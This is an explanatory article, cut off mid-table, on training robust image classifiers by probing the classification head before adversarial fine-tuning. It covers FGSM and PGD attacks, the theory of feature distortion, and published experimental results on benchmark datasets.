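# Linear probing before adversarial fine-tuning in robust transfer learning

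## Adversarial fine-tuning and the new classification head

Linear probing before adversarial fine-tuning is a two-stage method for training an image classifier to withstand deliberate tampering with its inputs. It starts with a network already trained on a large collection of photographs. The first stage trains only the last layer, which is new for each task and starts with random weights. The second stage trains the whole network on images that an attack has altered. The usual procedure skips the first stage, and researchers disagree about whether this reduces accuracy, and for which networks.

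### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. The usual illustration, which opens *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is a picture of a panda. The classifier labels the original correctly and the altered copy incorrectly, though a person sees no difference between them. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found such changes by searching for those that increased the network's error. The same change often fooled a second network trained on different images, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

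Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, blamed the fact that networks behave almost linearly. Take a purely linear score, $w \cdot x$, and move every pixel value by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The score changes by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. No single pixel moves much, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and all the small contributions push the same way. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), does this to a real network by using the gradient of the loss in place of $w$:

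$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the true label, and $L$ for the loss, which grows as the network gives the true label less probability. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the most the attack may change any pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to between 0 and 1, so the common budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 allow changes of up to four and eight brightness levels.

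One big step is a crude way to climb. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack, takes several small ones:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel outside the budget to the nearest allowed value.

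Suppose the budget is 8 brightness levels, the step is 2, and three pixels have values 120, 64 and 250 with gradients 0.03, −0.0004 and 0.01. Only the signs of the gradients matter, so the first step gives 122, 62 and 252. If the signs stay the same, four steps give 128, 56 and 255, with the last pixel capped at the top of the scale. A fifth step would take the first pixel to 130, and the projection returns it to 128. In practice, PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, so a pixel changes direction if its sign flips. FGSM can't make this correction because it takes only one step.

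Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation searches for the worst perturbation $\delta$ within the budget for each labelled image in the dataset $D$. The outer minimisation searches for weights that keep the loss low on those perturbed images. In code, the training loop runs PGD against the current weights for each batch of images, then takes one ordinary training step on the altered images.

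If the inner search were exact, a small enough loss would guarantee that no attack within the budget could succeed on those images. PGD only approximates that search, so there is no such guarantee. To check how far off it might be, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks won't do much better, but it doesn't extend to other kinds of attack.

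Adversarial fine-tuning solves the same problem, except that most of $\theta$ starts from pretrained values. It is slow because each PGD step requires a forward and backward pass through the network. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (Zhao and Bagchi, 2025) reports training times for 40 epochs on a small dataset with one GPU. Ordinary fine-tuning took 2.26 hours, and adversarial fine-tuning with seven-step PGD took 13.50 hours.

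### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attack has altered them within a stated limit. Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the model, since a weak attack leaves a high score.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with settings fixed in advance: two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, a search for the smallest change to the image that changes the model's prediction, and a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

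A model's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used to test it. Mądry and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, it scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Croce and Hein found much larger gaps in other models. They retested 49 published models with AutoAttack, a set of several attacks, and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. One model scored 89.48% against a single variant of PGD and 0.00% against the full set. A gradient attack can fail in this way when a network is so confident that the gradient of its loss rounds to zero. PGD uses the sign of the gradient to choose the direction of each step, so it then cannot find adversarial examples even when they are close by.

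Robust accuracy depends on the perturbation budget as well as the attack. Every image within 4/255 of the original is also within 8/255, so accuracy against a perfect attack cannot rise as the budget grows. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) took an adversarially pretrained Swin Transformer (an image network built on attention) and trained only its last layer to classify dog breeds. Clean accuracy was 91.55%. Under AutoAttack, the model scored 73.5% at 4/255 and 30.9% at 8/255, while ten-step PGD at 8/255 gave 45.45%. All three robust figures describe the same training procedure on the same dataset, so a comparison between methods is meaningful only if it uses the same attack and budget.

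### The backbone and the new head

An image classifier of this kind has two parts. The backbone turns an image into a list of numbers, the feature vector $z$. The classification head is a single linear layer that turns the features into one score per class:

$$\text{scores} = Wz + b$$

The matrix $W$ has one row for each class. A backbone pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, typically comes with a head of 1,000 rows for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. None of those rows separates a Boeing 737-700 from a 737-800, so a new task like this needs a new head, which is normally filled with random numbers. The head is tiny compared with the backbone. The base-size Swin Transformer has between 80 and 90 million weights and produces 1,024 features, so a head for 100 aircraft types adds only 102,500 weights, including biases.

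The training signal reaches the backbone through the head's weights $W$, which are random at the start, so the first updates to the pretrained weights depend partly on random values. These updates may cause feature distortion, a change in the pretrained features that loses information useful beyond the training examples. In adversarial fine-tuning, the attack's gradient also passes through the random head, so the first perturbations exploit the errors of a classifier that has not yet learned to classify.

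Four training procedures deal with the new head differently.

| Procedure | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end adversarial fine-tuning | Backbone and random head move together; attacked images | None |
| Standard linear probing, then adversarial fine-tuning | Only the head moves; clean images | Backbone and head move; attacked images |
| Robust linear probing, then adversarial fine-tuning | Only the head moves; attacked images | Backbone and head move; attacked images |
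| Linear probing alone | Only the head moves; clean or attacked images | None |

Robust linear probing trains the classification head on adversarial examples while the backbone's weights stay frozen. PGD generates these examples by backpropagating through every layer of the backbone to the pixels, and each training step then updates only the head. Hua and colleagues used the same PGD attack, with seven steps of 2/255 each and a perturbation budget of 8/255, for both linear probing and the adversarial fine-tuning that follows.

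Linear probing alone is the safest procedure for the pretrained features because it cannot change them. But those features also limit its accuracy. If two aircraft types map to the same point in feature space, no linear head can separate them.

### Standard and robust backbones

A standard backbone is pretrained only on clean images, while a robust backbone is pretrained with adversarial training. The robust backbones that Hua and colleagues downloaded had been trained on ImageNet using three-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

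Robust backbones are scarce. Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and colleagues (2025) compared 40 pretrained backbones in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, and only five were robust. They knew of no robust backbones among small networks (5 to 10 million weights). One reason is compute, because PGD needs extra passes for every image in a very large pretraining set. According to *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025), another reason is that the people who build pretrained models want features that serve many purposes, and they tend to leave robustness to whoever fine-tunes the model later. As a result, nearly all widely used public models are standard.

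Hua and colleagues tested the two-stage recipe on robust backbones, but someone who downloads a popular model today will almost certainly get a standard one. Their findings on probing may not carry over to standard backbones.

### The datasets

Most of the experiments use five small datasets, with the larger CIFAR-10 included for comparison. The last column gives the accuracy of blind guessing, which some adversarially fine-tuned models barely exceed.

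| Dataset | Subject | Classes | Training images per class | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | Objects of many kinds | 257 | 57 | 0.4% |
| CUB-200 | Bird species | 200 | about 27 | 0.5% |
| Stanford Dogs | Dog breeds | 120 | about 90 | 0.8% |
| Stanford Cars | Car models | 196 | about 35 | 0.5% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | Aircraft variants | 100 | about 33 | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 10 | 5,000 | 10% |

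The counts for the first three follow the splits of Hua and colleagues, who held back a few training images per class for validation. Those for cars and aircraft follow the splits of Heuillet and colleagues, which have 6,922 and 3,334 training images. Ngnawé and colleagues reused both sets of splits, which makes results easier to compare across the papers. The car and aircraft test sets have only 1,000 images each, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and a one-point gap between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

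The datasets also differ in how much a pretrained backbone must adapt to them. Caltech256 covers a wide variety of objects, like ImageNet, while the aircraft classes differ in details such as fuselage length. The Stanford Dogs classes look just as fine-grained, but their photographs come from ImageNet, so a backbone pretrained on ImageNet has already been trained on these breeds. CIFAR-10 has plenty of training data, but its images are only 32 by 32 pixels. Hua and colleagues enlarged them to fit their networks, and they look quite unlike the photographs in the pretraining set.

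### Three positions

Researchers have taken three positions on how to adversarially fine-tune a pretrained backbone. Hua and colleagues propose first training the head on attacked images with the backbone frozen, which they call robust linear initialization. They and others also argue that the backbone must be robust before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning on a small dataset cannot fully make up for robustness missing from pretraining. Ngnawé and colleagues, who work mainly with standard backbones, propose starting on clean images and gradually raising the attack strength. They aim to avoid suboptimal transfer, where clean accuracy ends up far below what ordinary fine-tuning reaches.

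## Why training the head first should protect pretrained features

The case for training the head first comes from research on non-adversarial fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) studied why fine-tuned models often do badly on images unlike their training set, such as photographs when the training images were sketches. They attributed this to feature distortion caused by the randomly initialized head.

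Kumar and colleagues' remedy was linear probing followed by ordinary fine-tuning, which they call LP-FT. A few earlier projects had used it as a rule of thumb, and Kumar and colleagues added a theory of why it should work. Unlike the two-stage method for robust models, LP-FT uses clean images throughout.

### The gradient that reaches the backbone

The theory uses about the simplest model that has both a backbone and a head. The backbone is a matrix $B$ that turns an input $x$ of $d$ numbers into $k$ features, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. The model predicts a single number instead of a class, so the head is a single vector $v$:

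$$f(x) = v^\top B x$$

Training minimises the squared error over the $n$ training examples:

$$L(v,B) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i^2, \qquad e_i = v^\top B x_i - y_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the prediction error on example $i$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to that example's features $z_i = Bx_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = 2\,e_i\,v$$

So the training signal that reaches the backbone is the head's weights times the prediction error. To get the gradient for the backbone's own weights, multiply by the input and add up the examples:

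$$\nabla_B L = 2\sum_i e_i\, v\, x_i^\top$$

(The main text of the paper prints this gradient with its sign reversed. The appendix has it right.)

Now take some other input $u$ and ask how one training step of size $\eta$ changes its features. The step subtracts $\eta \nabla_B L$ from $B$, so the features of $u$ change by

$$\Delta(Bu) = -2\eta \sum_i e_i\,(x_i^\top u)\, v$$

The factor $x_i^\top u$ measures how much $u$ overlaps with training example $i$. If $u$ is orthogonal to every training example, every term is zero at every step, so training leaves the pretrained features of $u$ unchanged. If $u$ overlaps with the training examples, its features move along $v$. With a random head, the errors are large and $v$ is random, so the features move far in an arbitrary direction.

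Training therefore changes the features along the directions the training data spans and leaves them unchanged along all others. Kumar and colleagues call this mismatch feature distortion. The head learns to work with the changed features, so it gives wrong answers on inputs whose features did not change.

With a good initial head, the same directions can change, but they change less because $e_i$ multiplies every term in the sum.

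The same product appears in an image classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss. The gradient at the features is $W^\top(p - y)$, where $p$ lists the predicted probabilities and $y$ is 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, built a later refinement of the theory on this expression. With 100 aircraft types, an untrained head typically gives the true type a probability of around 1%, so almost every image starts with an error of about 0.99 on its true class. (Adversarial fine-tuning has the same gradient, computed on attacked images.)

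The exact claim about unchanged directions doesn't carry over to deep networks, because their layers are not linear and training on one photograph usually shifts the features of other photographs at least a little.

### A worked example

A model with two inputs and one feature is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the correct output is $3x_1 + 4x_2$ and pretraining has found the perfect feature, $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$. In matrix form, $B = (0.6,\ 0.8)$, and the correct head is $v = 5$.

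The training set contains only the input $(1, 0)$, with target 3. The test input is $(0, 1)$, for which the correct answer is 4. The second coordinate is always 0 in training, so information about how the output depends on it can come only from the pretrained feature.

With a random head, $v = 1$, the model predicts 0.6, so the error is −2.4. The backbone's gradient is $2 \times (-2.4) \times 1 \times (1, 0) = (-4.8,\ 0)$, and a step of size 0.01 moves $B$ from $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ to $(0.648,\ 0.8)$. The same step moves the head from 1 to 1.0288. The training prediction improves slightly, to 0.667. But the first backbone weight has grown by 8% while the second hasn't changed, so the ratio between them, which was exactly right after pretraining, is now wrong.

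Linear probing keeps $B$ fixed and solves $0.6v = 3$, which gives $v = 5$. The error and gradient are now both zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. On the test input, the model correctly predicts $5 \times 0.8 = 4$.

Real probes don't fit perfectly, so the table also includes a head with a small error. The last two rows show the result of training to convergence with very small steps.

| | Random head, $v=1$ | Nearly fitted head, $v=4.9$ | Fitted head, $v=5$ |
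|---|---|---|---|
| Training prediction (target 3) | 0.6 | 2.94 | 3 |
| Error | −2.4 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Change in first backbone weight after one step | +0.048 | +0.0059 | 0 |
| Change in second backbone weight after one step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First backbone weight after full training | 1.64 | 0.612 | 0.6 |
| Test prediction after full training (target 4) | 1.46 | 3.92 | 4 |

Starting from the random head, training reaches the target by increasing both the head and the first backbone weight. The head ends at 1.83 and the backbone weight at 1.64, and their product is 3, so the training error is zero. But the test prediction is $1.83 \times 0.8 = 1.46$, far below 4, and this error can't be detected from the training loss. A random head could just as easily start at −1, in which case both weights end up negative and the model predicts −1.46.

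The nearly fitted head starts with an error 40 times smaller than the random head's, but its first backbone change is only about eight times smaller because the gradient is also multiplied by the head's weight, which is 4.9 instead of 1. Over the full run, the larger weight helps because a small change in the feature is enough to correct the output. The first backbone weight moves by 0.012 in total, compared with 1.04 with the random head. Tomihari and Sato found that larger head weights also reduce feature change in classifiers.

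### The theorem

Kumar and colleagues proved that fine-tuning from a random head causes this kind of error much more generally. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- An ideal backbone $B_\star$ and an ideal head $v_\star$ give the correct output, $v_\star^\top B_\star x$, for every input.
- The pretrained backbone $B_0$ is close to the ideal one. Their distance, after rotating the features to match as well as possible, is at most $\gamma$.
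- The training examples span $m$ directions, with $m$ smaller than $d-k$. The paper's illustrative sizes are 10,000 inputs, 100 features and 5,000 spanned directions.
- Test inputs vary in every direction, including those missing from the training data.
- Every direction that the pretrained backbone responds to lies at least partly outside the training span. The number $c$, between 0 and 1, is the length of the outside part for the unit-length direction where that part is shortest, and it must be above zero.
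- Training takes vanishingly small gradient steps on the squared error.

Let $w_\star = B_\star^\top v_\star$ be the correct predictor written as a single vector, and let $v_0$ be the starting head. Then at every moment of fine-tuning, the average squared error on the test distribution, $L_{\text{ood}}$, satisfies

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{c}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min\!\big(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|\big)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2} - \gamma\right)$$

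The factor $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ measures how much the test inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. The quantity $\varphi$ measures how badly the starting head is aligned with the ideal one:

$$\varphi^2 = \big|(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2\big|$$

A head of all zeros has a large $\varphi$. So, with high probability, does a head drawn from a normal distribution, whatever its scale.

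The bound holds throughout training, so it applies even if fine-tuning stops early. With perfect features ($\gamma = 0$), the right-hand side is positive, so fine-tuning from a misaligned head always leaves some test error, while linear probing alone leaves none (provided the training data covers every feature). With poor features, $\gamma$ is large and the right-hand side is negative, so the bound holds trivially. The proof also drops constant factors, which makes the bound more useful for identifying what affects the error than for calculating it.

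In the worked example, $k=1$, $c = 0.8$, $\|w_\star\| = 5$ and $\gamma = 0$. Meeting the condition on $m$ requires a third, irrelevant input, which changes none of the numbers. Starting from $v_0 = 1$ gives $\varphi^2 = |5^2 - 25^2| = 600$. If the test inputs have a mean square of 1 in each direction and no correlation between directions, the bound is 0.54. The actual root-mean-square error after training is 2.54, so the bound holds but is loose.

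The proof depends on a quantity that never changes during fine-tuning:

$$v v^\top - B B^\top$$

It stays constant because the head and the backbone are trained together. The head's gradient is the error times the features, and the backbone's gradient is the error times the head, so when the head changes a lot, the backbone has to change too.

Fine-tuning from a random head almost never reaches low test error at any point. Features outside the training span never change, so low error on those inputs requires the final head to be close to $v_\star$. Low error on all the other inputs then requires the part of the backbone that this head uses to be close to where it started. If both conditions hold, the constant quantity implies that the starting head was also aligned with $v_\star$, which a random head almost never is.

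In the worked example, the constant is $v^2 - b_1^2 - b_2^2$, where $v$ is the head weight and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the two backbone weights. With the random head, it is $1 - 0.36 - 0.64 = 0$. Since $b_2$ stays at 0.8, a correct test answer requires $v = 5$, and a correct training answer then requires $b_1 = 0.6$. The constant for that solution is $25 - 0.36 - 0.64 = 24$. Training from the random head keeps the constant at 0, so it can't reach this solution.

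The theory covers much less of what happens once fine-tuning starts from a good head. Kumar and colleagues proved that if the pretrained features are perfect, a probed head makes every gradient zero, so fine-tuning does not change the model. But the probed model is already perfect in that case and doesn't need fine-tuning, and they call this a first-cut result. When the features are imperfect, the best head usually still leaves some error on the training data, and fine-tuning then changes the backbone to reduce it. They could not prove an upper limit on the damage this does. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) studied a nonlinear model that lacks one feature the task needs. LP-FT does not reach zero test error in that model, because the probed head adjusts its other weights to make up for the missing feature.

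Imperfect features are also the reason to fine-tune. Under similar assumptions, Kumar and colleagues showed that full fine-tuning beats linear probing on new data from the training distribution, because it can correct features that don't quite fit the task. LP-FT is meant to make those corrections without the distortion.

### The experiments

To test whether real networks behave this way, Kumar and colleagues trained on six datasets and tested on ten others that differ from them to varying degrees. They used standard backbones and clean training images, and attacked none of the test images. Even the images in ImageNet-A, which its creators call natural adversarial examples, are unaltered photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong. The results are about distribution shift, where test images are of a different kind from the training images, and give no direct evidence about robust accuracy.

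Most backbones were ResNet-50s, a common convolutional network. For ImageNet, the backbone was a vision transformer from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The researchers chose learning rates using only held-out images from the training distribution. They repeated most runs three times, but ran ImageNet once per setting. For ImageNet, they ran each stage of LP-FT for half as many epochs as full fine-tuning, so that both methods used the same compute.

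On new images from the training distribution, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% and linear probing 82.9%. On the ten shifted test sets the order reversed, with 59.3% for full fine-tuning and 66.2% for linear probing. So full fine-tuning was about 2 points better in-distribution and 7 points worse out-of-distribution. LP-FT averaged 85.7% and 68.9%. That puts it ahead of full fine-tuning by 0.6 points in-distribution, which the abstract rounds up to 1, and by almost 10 points out-of-distribution. The conference version of the paper by Kumar and colleagues gives all ten out-of-distribution results:

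| Training images → test images | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → STL (same subjects, another collection) | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1 (close replica) | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30 (same categories, other subtypes) | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17 (same animal groups, other species) | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet (sketches → photos, paintings, clip art) | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
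| FMoW (satellite images, North America → Africa and Europe) | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| ImageNet → ImageNetV2 (close replica) | 71.5 | 69.7 | 71.6 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-R (artworks and other renditions) | 52.4 | 70.6 | 72.9 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 | 48.4 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 27.8 | 45.7 | 49.1 |

The gain from LP-FT over full fine-tuning varies widely across test sets. LP-FT scored more than 20 points higher on each of DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, which together account for 70% of the total improvement. On the two close replicas, it gained 1.2 and 0.1 points. That fits the theory, since a replica contains few directions that the training data lacks. The paper counts LP-FT as the best method on all ten test sets, though linear probing scored 0.9 points higher on Entity-30, a gap within the run-to-run uncertainty.

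One comparison suggests that LP-FT helps specifically with shifted data, rather than simply being a better way to train. Kumar and colleagues picked checkpoints from both methods that scored exactly 97.2% on CIFAR-10, then tested them on STL. LP-FT scored 90.2% and full fine-tuning scored 81.8%.

### Measuring how far the features moved

Kumar and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved the features, because better accuracy alone doesn't show that they were preserved. They passed each held-out image through the ResNet-50 backbone before and after fine-tuning, took the Euclidean distance between the two feature vectors, and averaged over the dataset. On Living-17, the features of images from the training distribution moved by 0.0188 under full fine-tuning and 0.0011 under LP-FT. Across five datasets, the reduction ranged from about ninefold on the satellite images to about a thousandfold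 on DomainNet, where LP-FT also had its largest gain in accuracy.

The theory also predicts that features should move more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. This happened in nine of ten comparisons, all except full fine-tuning on the satellite images, but the gap was modest. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of unfamiliar images by 0.0167, only 11% less than those of familiar ones. In the linear model, the features of an input outside the training span don't move at all. Distance is also an imperfect measure of distortion, because features can move far without losing useful information.

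Some of the reduction may come from the learning rate. LP-FT worked best with smaller learning rates than full fine-tuning, and on ImageNet the researchers searched a range ten times lower for its second stage. A smaller learning rate changes the backbone less, whether or not the head is already trained. This effect is hard to separate from that of the trained head, because a model can use smaller steps when it doesn't have to learn the head from scratch.

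Other ways of protecting the backbone also helped, which supports the general idea. On Living-17, full fine-tuning scored 77.7% on shifted images in this comparison. Giving the head a learning rate ten times the backbone's raised that to 80.4%, penalising movement away from the pretrained weights gave 80.0%, and LP-FT reached 82.6%. Early stopping helped less. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% over the ten test sets, compared with 67.1% for linear probing tuned the same way.

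### When the argument weakens

The theory depends on good pretrained features, and protecting them is less useful when they need improvement. Kumar and colleagues tested this by replacing the Living-17 backbone with an older one that had scored 10% worse on ImageNet. Full fine-tuning then beat linear probing on both familiar and shifted images, with 71% to 66% on the shifted ones.

LP-FT can lose some of what linear probing preserves. With a CLIP ResNet-50 on Living-17, linear probing scored 78.6% on shifted images, LP-FT 77.0% and full fine-tuning 67.3%. With a CLIP vision transformer, the figures were 87.6%, 86.1% and 81.5%. In both cases, fine-tuning after probing lowered accuracy on shifted images by about 1.5 points but raised it on in-distribution images.

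Dataset size also matters. The training sets in these experiments ranged from about 20,000 images to over a million, while the aircraft dataset has 3,334. A very small training set may not cover even its own distribution, so distorted features could hurt accuracy on ordinary test images as well as shifted ones. Kumar and colleagues cite Kornblith, Shlens and Le, who found that linear probing could beat fine-tuning when there were very few examples, but that fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than about 30 images per class. The bird, car and aircraft datasets have about that many images per class.

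Probing first may also offer too little protection when data is scarce. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a whole vision transformer on limited data often made it notably worse, even when the head was trained first.

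## The case for probing first: robust linear initialization

Hua and colleagues applied head-first training to adversarial fine-tuning. Their method is designed for a robust backbone, and their main experiments use a base-size Swin Transformer that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Such a backbone can lose more in fine-tuning than the ones Kumar and colleagues studied, because its features both separate the classes and change relatively little when an attacker changes the pixels. Updates from a random head could damage both properties.

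### The algorithm

Robust linear initialization, or RoLI, solves the min-max problem of adversarial training twice. Write $\theta_0$ for the pretrained backbone weights and $W$ for the head, including its biases. The first stage keeps the backbone fixed and finds

$$W_1 = \arg\min_{W}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y;\ \theta_0, W)\Big]$$

The second stage minimises the same quantity over the backbone and the head together, starting from $(\theta_0, W_1)$. Training the head on clean images in the first stage takes less compute but gives somewhat lower robust accuracy.

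The first stage is a much easier optimisation problem than the second. For any fixed perturbation, the cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the head's weights, and the maximum of convex functions is also convex. If PGD always found the worst perturbation, the first stage would therefore have no bad local minima, and the head's random starting values would hardly matter. The second stage is not convex, so its result can depend on where it starts.

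Both stages use a perturbation budget of 8/255, twice that used in pretraining. Hua and colleagues trained for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 40 on Caltech256 and Stanford Dogs, and 60 on CUB-200. They chose learning rates by validation performance and kept the best epoch of each run. Their robust accuracies are for ten-step PGD at 8/255 unless another attack is named.

### Inherited robustness

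The method grew out of a surprising result on Caltech256. Robust linear probing alone scored 54.47% under attack, while end-to-end adversarial fine-tuning scored 49.13%. Hua and colleagues proposed that a fine-tuned model inherits some of its robustness from pretraining and learns the rest from attacked images during fine-tuning.

They measured the inherited robustness by fine-tuning the same robust backbone on clean images only. The model sees no attacks during this training, so any robustness left at the end must come from pretraining. They compared full fine-tuning and linear probing with four methods that train the head plus a small number of other weights. Bias tuning changes only the constants that each layer adds to its output. LoRA adds a small trainable correction to some of the attention weights, adapters add small extra layers, and visual prompts add trainable inputs to each attention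 block.

| Caltech256, robust Swin backbone | Clean accuracy after clean training | PGD accuracy after clean training | PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 87.89 | 0.16 | 49.13 |
| Bias tuning | 88.49 | 0.79 | 52.43 |
| LoRA | 87.24 | 1.49 | 50.25 |
| Adapters | 87.35 | 3.90 | 52.73 |
| Visual prompts | 86.61 | 11.50 | 53.07 |
| Linear probing | 85.01 | 47.10 | 54.47 |

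Clean full fine-tuning removed almost all the robustness, while clean linear probing kept 47.10% and lost less than three points of clean accuracy. Even bias tuning, which leaves the great majority of the weights unchanged, removed nearly all the robustness. Small changes to a robust backbone can apparently destroy its robustness if the training loss doesn't penalize them.

A little algebra shows why a linear head can inherit robustness. Suppose an attack moves an image's features from $z$ to $z + \Delta z$. Let $g$ be the gap between the score of the true class $y$ and that of a rival class $j$ on the clean image. The attack makes the rival win only if

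$$(w_j - w_y)\cdot \Delta z > g, \qquad \text{which requires} \qquad \|\Delta z\| > \frac{g}{\|w_j - w_y\|}$$

where $w_y$ and $w_j$ are the two classes' rows of the head. If the gap is 3 and the difference between the rows has length 2, the features must move by more than 1.5. How far an attacker can move them depends entirely on the backbone, and probing doesn't touch it. Probing only has to find rows that leave large gaps relative to that movement. Clean full fine-tuning can increase the gaps by making the features more sensitive to the pixels, and this lets an attacker move them further.

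The advantage of probing was smaller in the other tests. With a robust vision transformer on Caltech256, robust accuracy was 32.72% after clean probing and 6.41% after full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10 with the Swin backbone, the figures were 21.91% and 0.92%, but probing also lowered clean accuracy by eight points. Hua and colleagues attribute this to features that did not suit the new images and that probing could not adapt.

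They calculated that adversarial training supplied 99% of the final robustness on Caltech256 with full fine-tuning, but only 13% with linear probing. The 99% figure is misleading because clean fine-tuning destroys inherited robustness, while adversarial fine-tuning penalises losing it, so the adversarially fine-tuned model may have kept much more. The same adversarial fine-tuning reached only 34.77% robustness from a standard backbone, compared with about 49% from the robust one, so robust pretraining added about 14 points.

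*A Guide to Robust Generalization*, a later benchmark, gives some support for inherited robustness across more architectures. In its linear probing ranking, four robust backbones, each paired with two adversarial losses, took the top eight places. That ranking uses a Borda count, which awards points for each entry's position in separate comparisons. Ranked by total score instead, the same eight entries place anywhere from 1st to 53rd, so the size of the advantage is less certain than the first ranking suggests.

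### Predicting when a probe will do well

Probing alone beat end-to-end adversarial fine-tuning on Caltech256 and lost badly on CIFAR-10. Hua and colleagues looked for a way to predict which would happen. They suspected that a robust probe does well when a clean probe does, and they defined two relative differences to test this:

$$\text{acc}^T = \frac{\text{acc}(LP_{\text{clean}}) - \text{acc}(FT_{\text{clean}})}{\text{acc}(FT_{\text{clean}})}, \qquad \text{rob}^T = \frac{\text{rob}(LP_{\text{adv}}) - \text{rob}(FT_{\text{adv}})}{\text{rob}(FT_{\text{adv}})}$$

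The relative difference $(LP - FT)/FT$ compares linear probing ($LP$) with full fine-tuning from a random head ($FT$). The first value for each dataset uses clean accuracy after clean training, and the second uses robust accuracy after adversarial training. On Caltech256, the best models give $(85.01 - 87.89)/87.89 = -0.03$ for clean accuracy and $(54.47 - 49.13)/49.13 = +0.11$ for robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the values are −0.08 and −0.37. Linear probing has lower clean accuracy on both datasets, but higher robust accuracy only on Caltech256, where the clean accuracy gap is smaller.

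Across 51 models with different training settings on all five datasets, the two quantities had a correlation of 0.896. Clean runs take far less compute than adversarial ones, so a practitioner could use them to estimate whether robust probing is worthwhile before running any attacks.

The evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests. Hua and colleagues paired every fine-tuned model with every probed model on the same dataset, so five models of one kind and six of the other gave 30 points for CIFAR-10. Those points reuse the same 11 models, so they are not independent. Much of the correlation probably also comes from differences between datasets, and there are only five datasets. The correlation also concerns the probe alone, and fine-tuning on a dataset where the probe does badly could still benefit from using it as a starting point.

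### Full fine-tuning from a probed head

The main experiment uses the robust Swin backbone and compares adversarial full fine-tuning starting from a random head or a robustly probed head. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255.

| Dataset | Random head | Probe alone | Probed head, then full fine-tuning | Gain over random head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.02 / 59.12 | 84.16 / 37.30 | 94.18 / 60.85 | +1.16 / +1.73 |
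| CIFAR-100 | 74.36 / 35.62 | 67.65 / 25.46 | 76.25 / 37.38 | +1.89 / +1.76 |
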